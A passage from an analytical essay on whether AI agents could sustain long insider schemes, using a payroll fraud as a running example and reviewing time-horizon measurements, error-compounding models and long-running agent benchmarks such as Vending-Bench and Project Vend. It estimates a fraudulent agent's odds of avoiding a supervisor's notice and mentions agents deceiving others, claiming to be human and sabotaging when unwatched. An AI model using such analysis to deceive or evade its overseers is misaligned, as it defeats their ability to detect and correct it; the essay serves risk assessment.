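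He has a good case about the level of performance. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But they found similar trends over time in the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau in the messier half. The 30% figure comes from models released by early 2025 and depends on how long the messier tasks were. Messiness is therefore a reason to lower an estimate of what a particular agent can do at work, but much weaker evidence that agents have stopped improving.

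Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He was able to check 35 of the 46 task families that METR used. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. A model trained on a task's solution may look more skilled than it is, and an AI insider planning a fraud at a particular company will not have the answer in its training data. Memorization explains less of the trend, because each new model would have to have memorized more of the answers than the last.

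Witkin's complaint about pay is less convincing. METR paid participants $50 to $100 an hour, so he argues that they earned more by working slowly, which would make tasks look longer and agents more capable. But he also says that anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task, and whoever finished fastest received a bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. On a task that averages four hours, someone on $80 an hour who wastes an hour earns an extra $80 but could lose the $320 bonus for finishing first. Working slowly would earn them more only if their chance of winning that bonus was less than about one in four.

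Witkin calculates that METR had around three successful attempts per task, many by the same people. With so small a sample, one unusually fast or slow person can change a task's measured length considerably, though such errors partly cancel out over many tasks.

Defenders of the chart often reply that benchmarks in other fields show similar growth. In a comment at Transformer, the publication that ran his critique, Witkin answered that those benchmarks have the same faults as METR's. Many rely on guessed human times, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard on all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be. Still, shared faults would produce a rising trend by themselves only if they grew worse each year, and Witkin does not show that they do.

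### Is a ten-hour task ten times as hard as a one-hour task?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the results of 26 AI models. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. In their fuller version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, because two tasks that each take a person an hour may not be equally hard for an agent, and the gap may be large.

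They found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks that take between two and 30 minutes, but rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likewise argues that equal steps on AI measures in general may not be equal gains in ability.

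To check for overfitting, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both their versions did better than METR's shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's published confidence intervals.

The best agents' 50% horizons passed this flat stretch long ago, and their 80% horizons more recently. The 27 minutes that METR reported for Opus 4.5 is just inside it, where a small change in ability can move a horizon by many minutes. This is another reason to give that figure little weight.

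None of this overturns the growth trend, which Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR may therefore be measuring general ability on its tasks quite well, even where the conversion into minutes is wrong.

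The regular relationship between human time and difficulty has been shown only up to about 30 hours, where the data end, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume it continues beyond that. If difficulty is nearly flat between, say, 40 and 200 hours, an agent that reaches 40 could reach 200 with a minor improvement. If it rises steeply, agents could remain below 40 for years. An assessor concerned with frauds that take 35 to 95 hours needs results on tasks of that length to tell which is the case.

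### Using a published horizon

An assessor who wants to argue that an agent is too weak for a job should use the top of the confidence interval. At its central estimate of 12 hours, Opus 4.6 seems well short of a 50% chance of completing the payroll fraud, but its upper limit of 66 hours falls in the middle of the range estimated for the fraud's length. A newcomer without the accountant's knowledge of the firm would take longer, which widens the gap again, but the horizon alone does not rule the job out. Someone deciding whether to rely on the agent for useful work should start from the bottom of the interval, because the risk there is overestimating the agent.

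Comparisons between two agents are more trustworthy than either agent's figure, provided that METR tested both on the same suite and analysed them the same way, because a badly estimated human time for a task skews both figures in the same direction. Comparisons across suites don't have this advantage, as the two figures for GPT-5 show.

A time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't transfer directly to work in an accounts office. On METR's suite, the time a task takes a person is a good predictor of whether an agent will succeed. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak link between the two on tasks that involve understanding video, and that other researchers found the same across a broad range of economically useful work. Where the link is weak, knowing how long a job takes a person doesn't help much in predicting whether an agent can do it, and the agent may have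 no meaningful horizon for that kind of work.

The agent may also have no published figure. METR says it sometimes measures a model long after release and skips some models. METR also uses its own harness, which may be better or worse than the one the organization has bought.

An organization can run its own small test of the agent. It could choose 20 different tasks of about the length it is worried about, confirm the human times with its own staff, and run the agent in its real harness. If the agent completes 16 of them, its success rate is 80%, with a 95% margin of about 18 percentage points either way. That is enough to distinguish an agent that usually succeeds at such tasks from one that succeeds half the time, without assuming the shape of a curve.

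## Working out the chance of finishing a longer job

No task in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite is as long as the payroll fraud, and an organization could hardly build its own set of tasks that long, since confirming the human times for 20 jobs of 40 hours each would take 800 hours of skilled work. Any estimate for such a job therefore depends on an assumption about how the risk of failure builds up as the work goes on, and the published models differ widely on this.

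### LeCun's formula

LeCun's argument starts from a single step. If a model has the same chance e of going wrong at every step, its chance of getting through n steps without a mistake is

P = (1 − e)^n

For LeCun, a step is a token, a word or piece of a word that a language model produces one at a time. The arithmetic is the same for an agent's larger actions, such as running a command or sending an email.

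| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would finish a 100-step job a little more than a third of the time, and a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 tries.

The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved it for the length of job that a model can finish:

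H = ln s / ln p

Here p is the success rate per step, or 1 − e, and s is the success rate that the whole job requires. If s is 50%, a model can manage 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5%, and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of job a model can do, but a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point. Progress on short tests may therefore seem to slow while the length of job that models can finish keeps growing exponentially.

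LeCun's formula supports a permanent limit only if something stops e from falling. The formula gives no reason to expect that, so anyone who claims the limit is permanent needs a separate argument that e will stop falling.

### Errors that cluster and errors that agents repair

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes working agents. (An autoregressive model produces its output one token at a time, based on the tokens that came before.) The formula holds only if the chance of error is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error can be corrected.

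METR's repeated runs are good evidence that agents' failures are not independent. Agents tend to pass a given task every time or fail it every time, as GPT-5 did on most tasks near its time horizon, so their failures cluster in particular tasks.

An agent finishes more long jobs than the formula predicts if its errors cluster in some of them. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of steps on average, but half of its jobs carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 2% risk per step. It would finish 57% of 100-step jobs, compared with the 37% the formula predicts, and half of 1,000-step jobs, compared with almost none.

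Repairing mistakes can change the result even more. Miranda proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that an agent is either on track or off track at each step, and that an agent that has gone off track has some chance of getting back. In this model, an agent that slips on 1% of steps and has a 20% chance of recovering at each step after a slip will be on track about 95% of the time, however long the job lasts.

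Some mistakes can't be undone, though. If one mistake in twenty is irreparable, the agent has about a 61% chance of avoiding all such mistakes over 1,000 steps. That is far better than one in 23,000, but it still falls as the job gets longer. The chance of finishing a long job therefore depends on the rate of irreparable mistakes, which is much harder to measure than the rate of all mistakes.

The payroll fraud, for example, involved about 156 pay runs over six years. If an agent made a mistake in 1% of them and every mistake exposed the scheme, it would have a 21% chance of finishing undetected. If the supervisor noticed only one mistake in ten, the chance would be 86%. An agent can correct a wrong amount in the next pay run, but it can't make a supervisor forget what made her suspicious. Insider schemes probably involve more irreparable errors than software tasks, because an agent working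 on software can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

### What happens after a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the chance of error stays the same throughout a job. They wanted a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge, so they gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

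The researchers ran seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without a mistake. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99%, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer than small ones, even though their greater knowledge was no help in the task.

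Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. This could be because the models had more text to keep track of, or because that text contained their own wrong answers. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy was lower than at the start even when every answer in the record was correct, so the length of the text caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more wrong answers into the record. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own. For models with over 200 billion parameters, the length of the text barely reduced accuracy up to turn 100, but the wrong answers still reduced it.

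Self-conditioning makes long jobs less likely to succeed than LeCun's formula implies, because one early mistake raises the risk of error at every later step. However, the same researchers found that the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. At turn 100, these models were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. One possible reason is that their training rewards correct results, which weakens the tendency to continue a text in the way it has gone so far. Another is that they don't have access to their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approach each turn afresh.

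Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single turn. Another test measured the longest list of words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, managed no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected any, its result implies about one error in 9,750 steps. LeCun presented his argument in 2023 with a slide entitled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", and an error rate this low shows how much such models have improved since then.

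Sinha and colleagues' task, adding up a list, is much simpler than running a fraud, and they say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They found this in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. In one WebShop run, an agent searching an online shop kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough because it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in such a task was a mistake.

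The researchers tried two remedies. Telling the models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checking used up the space available for text and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. Keeping only the most recent turns in the record worked better. An agent running a long fraud could not safely use such a simple version of that remedy, because it would forget what it had told the supervisor.

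Later analysis of METR's results found that the risk of failure falls as tasks get longer, the opposite of what self-conditioning would produce. The analysis builds on a simple model by Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford.

### Ord's half-life

Real jobs don't divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measured a job's length in human time. He proposed that an agent's hazard rate, which is its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, stays constant. If T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

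S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

In this model, an agent's chance of finishing a task halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive sample halves over each half-life. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete half of all 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. Ord uses the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work is less likely to complete two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

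A constant hazard rate also fixes the ratios between an agent's horizons. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio of 0.25 is close to the predicted 0.32, given how noisy the data are.

The constant-hazard model fits newer AI models less well. Based on Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes.

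Ord noted that the model did not describe people. METR's human participants succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours. Their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, but Ord also suggested that the difference could come from combining the results of people of different ability. On longer tasks, the most able people account for a growing share of the successes, so the average falls more slowly than any one person's success rate would.

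### Why the hazard rate seems to fall

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds one number, k, to Ord's model:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls. At k = 0.6, for example, it drops by about a quarter each time the task length doubles.

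Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model by a statistically significant margin. This changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts that agents probably don't have a half-life. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Agents do better than he had estimated on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

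Most agents had a k of about 0.6, which changed little as models improved. Developers had reduced the hazard rate by about the same proportion at every task length, but had not made it fall faster as a task went on. For people, k was about 0.37. If a person and an agent both had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, these values would give the person a 34% chance of completing a 40-hour job and the agent 24%. For a 160-hour job, the chances would be 16% and 4%. This supports the sceptics' view that people's chance of success falls less than agents' as work gets longer, although differences in ability among METR's participants may explain some of the gap.

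A falling hazard rate could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. An agent that misunderstands its instructions will often fail early, while one that has chosen a sound approach may have little left to get wrong. However, METR's data show whether an agent completed a task but not when a failed run went wrong.

The pattern could also come from mixing easy tasks with impossible ones, a possibility Ord raised in his first essay. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It would complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 38% of 40-hour tasks. The average falls slowly at long lengths even though the hazard rate is constant within each task. The 38% would also mislead an assessor, because the agent's chance of finishing any given 40-hour job would be either 76% or almost zero. GPT-5 always passes some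 tasks and always fails others, which suggests that this mixing explains at least part of the result.

Mistakes in the human times can have a similar effect. In its March note on modelling, METR estimates that 80% of the individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks labelled 16 hours may therefore take five, and an agent that completes them looks better at long work than it is. Some short tasks take longer than their labels, so the agent looks worse at short work than it is. Both errors flatten the curve and make the hazard rate seem to fall faster.

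### One job, three curves

Claude Opus 4.6 is a good test of how much the choice of curve matters. METR's March note gives it a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of one hour 16 minutes. The 80% figure includes a 9% upward adjustment for errors in the human times, and would have been about 70 minutes without it. That matches the 70 minutes that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports for the most advanced model at the time of writing, which it doesn't name.

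Ord's curve needs only the 50% horizon. A 40-hour job is 3.34 times as long, so the chance of success is 2^(−3.34), or 10%. The Weibull curve also has to pass through 80% at 70 minutes, which requires a k of 0.49. Raising 3.34 to that power gives 1.80, and 2^(−1.80) is 29%. METR's logistic curve, rearranged around the 50% horizon, is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^b)

The two horizons require a b of 0.60, and the chance comes out at 33%.

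Claude Mythos Preview is the newest model for which METR has charted both horizons. Its 50% horizon is about 16 hours and its 80% horizon is about four hours, so its k is 0.82 and its b is 1. The table gives both models' chances on a 40-hour job, which is near the bottom of the range for the payroll fraud, and on a 160-hour job, which is about a month of full-time work.

| Agent and job | Constant hazard | Weibull | Logistic |
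|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 40 hours | 10% | 29% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 160 hours | 0.01% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 40 hours | 18% | 23% | 29% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 160 hours | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

For the 40-hour job, the Weibull and logistic curves give similar estimates. For the 160-hour job, they differ by a factor of two for Opus 4.6 and nearly nine for Mythos Preview, and the constant-hazard estimate is much lower than either. From the same test results, an assessor could therefore conclude that a month-long scheme is practically impossible or fairly likely to succeed.

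Mythos Preview has the longer horizon at both success rates, yet the Weibull and logistic curves in the table give it a lower chance than Opus 4.6 on both jobs. Its curve is steeper because its 80% horizon improved much more than its 50% horizon, and a steep curve falls quickly beyond the last data point. The two logistic curves cross at about 24 hours, where the suite has few tasks, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The lower chances therefore don't show that the newer model is worse at long work.

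Giving every model the same slope removes the oddity. Like Nguyen and Fithian, METR found that a shared slope predicts results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes. The Weibull curve and the usual logistic predicted about equally well. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops to about eight hours 20 minutes, and its chance of finishing the 40-hour job is 21%. Mythos Preview's chance is 32% if we use the same slope and leave its horizon at 16 hours. For the 160-hour job, the chances are 8% for Opus 4.6 and 13% for Mythos Preview. These seem the most sensible estimates to start from, although they still extend the curve well past the longest task.

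Uncertainty about the horizon affects the estimate at least as much as the choice of curve does. With k held at 0.49, the Weibull estimate of the chance of finishing the 40-hour job ranges from 16% to 58% across METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon.

The choice of tasks also has a large effect on the estimate. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions or solutions are public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to seven hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from five research engineering problems, on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems. Without the public tasks, the logistic estimate for the 40-hour job falls from 33% to about 25%.

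METR also tried to correct for errors in the human times. It added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and worked backward to estimate the horizons with no error. With the corrected figures, the logistic estimate for the 40-hour job drops to 22% and the Weibull estimate to 11%. The Weibull estimate for 160 hours falls from 9% to less than 1%, because k rises to about 0.66. METR warns against relying heavily on these corrections and can't rule out that the true effect on the 50% horizon is zero. Still, they suggest that some of the apparent fall in the hazard rate comes from errors in the tasks' human times.

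These percentages are averages over many tasks. If an agent's failures cluster in certain kinds of task, it may complete one kind of 40-hour fraud nearly every time and another kind never. A 29% chance therefore does not mean that at least one of three or four attempts at the same scheme would probably succeed.

The 40-hour job may already be within the range measured for the newest agents. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that METR's November update puts models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. This figure is second-hand and needs checking against METR's own results. If it refers to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, such an agent would have an even chance on the 40-hour job whichever curve the assessor used, since all three pass through the 50% horizon. The curves would still differ for the 160-hour job, with Ord's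 original model giving 6% and a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 giving 20%.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

An employer may want to know the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time, or its 99% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the constant-hazard curve gives about ten minutes, the logistic curve 19 seconds and the Weibull curve seven seconds. For Mythos Preview, the same curves give about 14, ten and five minutes. On the logistic curve, the 99% horizon would have grown thirtyfold between two models Anthropic produced within months of each other, while the 50% horizon grew by a third. A much more likely explanation is that the curves are unreliable at such high success rates.

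Small changes in the inputs can greatly change the 99% horizon. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon were three hours instead of four, its logistic 99% horizon would be under four minutes instead of ten. Ord reports an even larger disagreement in Hamilton's fits, where the Weibull 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he says the data don't show which curve is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

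Part of the problem is that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so a few failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the estimated success rate on tasks that take days. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

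People have the same kind of lapses. METR cites research suggesting that they fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. Its own staff got about 5% of the suite's shortest tasks wrong, so by that measure even they would have no 99% horizon. Anyone who objects that agents lack 99% reliability should first show that employees have it.

METR's suite of 228 tasks is also too small to measure such reliability. An agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks of the same length without failure before an assessor could be 95% confident that its success rate was at least 99%.

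An insider that needs to succeed only once may still need very high reliability, because a long scheme can consist of many short tasks that all have to go right. If any error would expose the scheme, an agent would need about a 99.6% chance of success on each pay run to have an even chance of getting through 156 of them. Those pay runs would take a human 13 hours in total, but the agent's chance of completing a single 13-hour task could be quite different.

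An organization could easily test an agent on five-minute payroll entries by running it on 300 varied ones in a copy of its payroll system. The same entries would take a person only 25 hours. Most pay runs are nearly identical, so an agent that handles the first few correctly will probably handle the rest. The test should therefore include occasions when something changes, such as a new tax year, a correction to an earlier payment or a question from an auditor.

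## Checking whether an agent keeps its plan over days and weeks

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, describe an agent as losing coherence when it drifts from its goal, forgets commitments or contradicts itself. A long job can fail this way even if none of its steps is hard. A test of 300 payroll entries would show how accurate an agent is but little about its coherence, because the agent could get every entry right without remembering any of the others.

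Chen and colleagues also separate three properties that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can process at once, and whether information survives from one session to the next. A model that can process a thousand pages at once may still start every session without any information from the last one, while an agent built on a model that can process much less may complete a long job if its harness stores the right notes. An assessor therefore can't tell from a model's advertised capacity whether an agent will still have access in March to what it reported to its supervisor in January.

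### How agents lose a plan

A model can use only the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens. When the record of a job outgrows the window, the harness has to drop part of it, usually the oldest text. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that scrolls through a long list of a project's contributors and loses the figures it read at the top.

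Many harnesses replace old text with a summary. Suppose a summary records that a client's books are reconciled up to March but leaves out the supervisor's request to see every payment above $5,000. The agent will then break a rule that is no longer in its context. Agents can also break rules that are still in context. Wang and colleagues describe an email agent instructed never to answer requests from outside the organization. After hundreds of routine internal messages, it replied to a polite outsider.

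Early mistakes make later work wrong when an agent treats them as facts. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent builds a table of records and forgets to exclude the deleted ones. Every later analysis that uses the table is wrong, even if the agent makes no other mistakes. This differs from the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which seeing old errors makes a model more likely to commit new ones.

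A false belief can ruin a whole job. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, founders of the AI testing company Andon Labs, had models run a simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed its orders had arrived when they had not. It tried to stock the machine, got errors, searched for a support team that did not exist, and announced it was closing the business after about 18 simulated days. It could have recovered by waiting for the delivery.

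Final steps are easy to forget because the main work already looks finished. Andon Labs has put an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, designed the interior and hired two employees, but forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna then contacted the employees and got one to come in at the last minute.

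Drift is more gradual. Each step follows reasonably from the one before, but the work moves away from its purpose. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes two agents that ran a small office shop, one as shopkeeper and the other as chief executive. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

### Tests that make the task longer

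Wang and colleagues tested the effect of task length by extending tasks in a controlled way, either inserting necessary steps between existing ones or joining several short tasks into one. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, and collected over 3,100 records of agents at work.

Success held steady or fell slowly as the first subtasks were added, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating system and database tasks. METR's curves decline more gently, but they average over many kinds of task, and each kind could drop sharply at a different length.

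The researchers then had a language model sort the failures into seven categories. Memory limits, forgotten instructions and false assumptions together made up 27.5%. The other 72.5% came from poor planning, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and accumulated errors. Better memory alone would therefore leave many of the failures in place. These shares are approximate, since the researchers checked the model's sorting against one person's labels on only 40 records, and two human experts agreed with each other less closely than that person did with the model. Wang and colleagues also conclude that stronger models alone probably won't solve the problem, but they base this on only two models, both already well behind the best when the paper appeared.

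*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by putting 14 agents into a shared online survival game for seven hours, all with the same harness, instructions and tools. Each agent controlled one character, which had to find food, make equipment, build a shelter and fight through dungeons. Nobody helped the agents or gave them ready-made scripts.

Most agents eventually recovered when the game alerted them to a problem. Every agent whose character starved found food, and when the game rejected a builder's chosen site, the builder always found a valid one eventually. Some were very inefficient, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which received 468 rejections before finding a valid site.

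The agents did worse when nothing prompted them. Five of them finished all 37 pieces of a shelter, which took hundreds of actions. The game's housing guide explained how to fit a door lock on the same page as the shelter instructions. The lock needed only two units of wood and one of stone. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder fitted it, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra turned to other activities as soon as the counter reached 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept the agents on task while they were building but made the shelter look complete before it was.

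Five shelters in a single run are too few to rank the models on memory, and the researchers call for repeated runs. The two agents may also have decided that a lock wasn't worth the trouble. Still, the pattern fits Luna's missing shop assistant. It matters for insiders because an agent gets no error message when it gives an auditor a different explanation from the one it gave in spring, so the inconsistency can go unnoticed until someone compares the two.

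### Running a business for a year

Andon Labs' second version of the vending test is one of the longest tests that agents take. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), lists a run at about 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks on the slide at 175 or fewer.

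TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, reports that a run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 60 to 100 million tokens. The harness keeps only 69,000 of them in view, according to the online summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. If both figures are right, the agent can see roughly a thousandth of a run at once and depends on notes and reminders for the rest.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the ranking. It started with $500 and finished with $11,182 on average, a large improvement over closing the business after 18 days. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, nearly six times as much, but no one has reported a person earning that much in the test. The balance also depends on bargaining and pricing, so an agent could keep to its plan for a year and still do poorly because it overpays its suppliers every week.

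Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls that model a step back in performance, although it deceived others less than earlier models had. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that followed fixed inventory rules.

That program had an advantage because its rules were fixed and couldn't be forgotten, and an agent can get the same advantage by writing its own program. In ASIWorld, Gemini 4 Argon built and locked its shelter with only 1,935 actions in the whole run because it used scripts for repetitive work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over 13,000 actions, mostly one at a time, and placed only one piece. The accountant's fake employee had to appear in every pay run for six years, but payroll software that carries the staff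 list forward would handle most of that automatically. The agent would then need its own memory mainly when something changed.

Real businesses are harder than simulated ones. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its job included keeping the shelves stocked, setting prices and avoiding bankruptcy. It lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

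For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent customer records, a tool for setting reminders, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Few weeks then ended in a loss. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

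Adding a chief executive agent as a manager helped less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it was one of the two agents in the all-night conversations. Anthropic notes that the chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and tended to miss the same problems. Better instructions eventually stopped the night-time drift, but the agents still needed a lot of human support.

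Luna, an AI agent, has a bigger task, which is managing a physical shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000. By September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a reporter's visit. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents start their own online businesses, lists ventures with between zero and four sales, all of them losing money. These agents seem to lack commercial judgment more than persistence, so a failing shop isn't evidence that its manager has forgotten what it was doing. Nor does a shop's survival prove that its manager remembered, since Andon Labs steps in when Luna needs help.

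### Accidents and sustained aims

An agent that loses its plan can still do harm, for example by deleting the wrong ledger or paying a supplier twice. But an agent whose errors are unrelated could not carry out the payroll fraud, which worked because every false entry served the same purpose. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, studied whether models' errors serve a consistent purpose or are unrelated, and whether this changes as tasks get longer and models get stronger.

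They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

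Suppose an agent has to pay a $100 invoice. If it pays $110 every time, the squared bias is 100, the variance is 0 and the incoherence is 0. If it pays $90 half the time and $110 the other half, the average is correct, so the bias is 0, the variance is 100 and the incoherence is 1. The total error is 100 in both cases, but only the first agent overpays on average. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a probability-based version of the formula, and for software repairs they compared which checks each attempt passed.

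Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, the models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions usually take longer, which could explain the result by itself, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more scattered.

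Model size had a mixed effect. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent, while on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these models larger reduced their systematic error (bias) faster than their inconsistency (variance).

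Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would support sceptics who doubt that an AI insider could carry out a long scheme, but there are several reasons for caution.

Incoherence is the share of an agent's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the agent becomes more reliable. If squared bias falls from 40 in an older agent to 4 in a newer one, and variance falls from 60 to 16, incoherence rises from 60% to 80% but total error drops by four-fifths. The newer agent would be much better at carrying out a plan, including a harmful one.

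The tasks also gave the models no reason to pursue anything except the right answer. The researchers believe that the training goals matched the intended goals on these tasks, and they worry that bias would dominate where the two differ. The measure could also miss some deliberate harm. If an agent sabotaged its work only when it thought nobody would check, it would do so in some runs and not in others, and part of that difference would count as variance.

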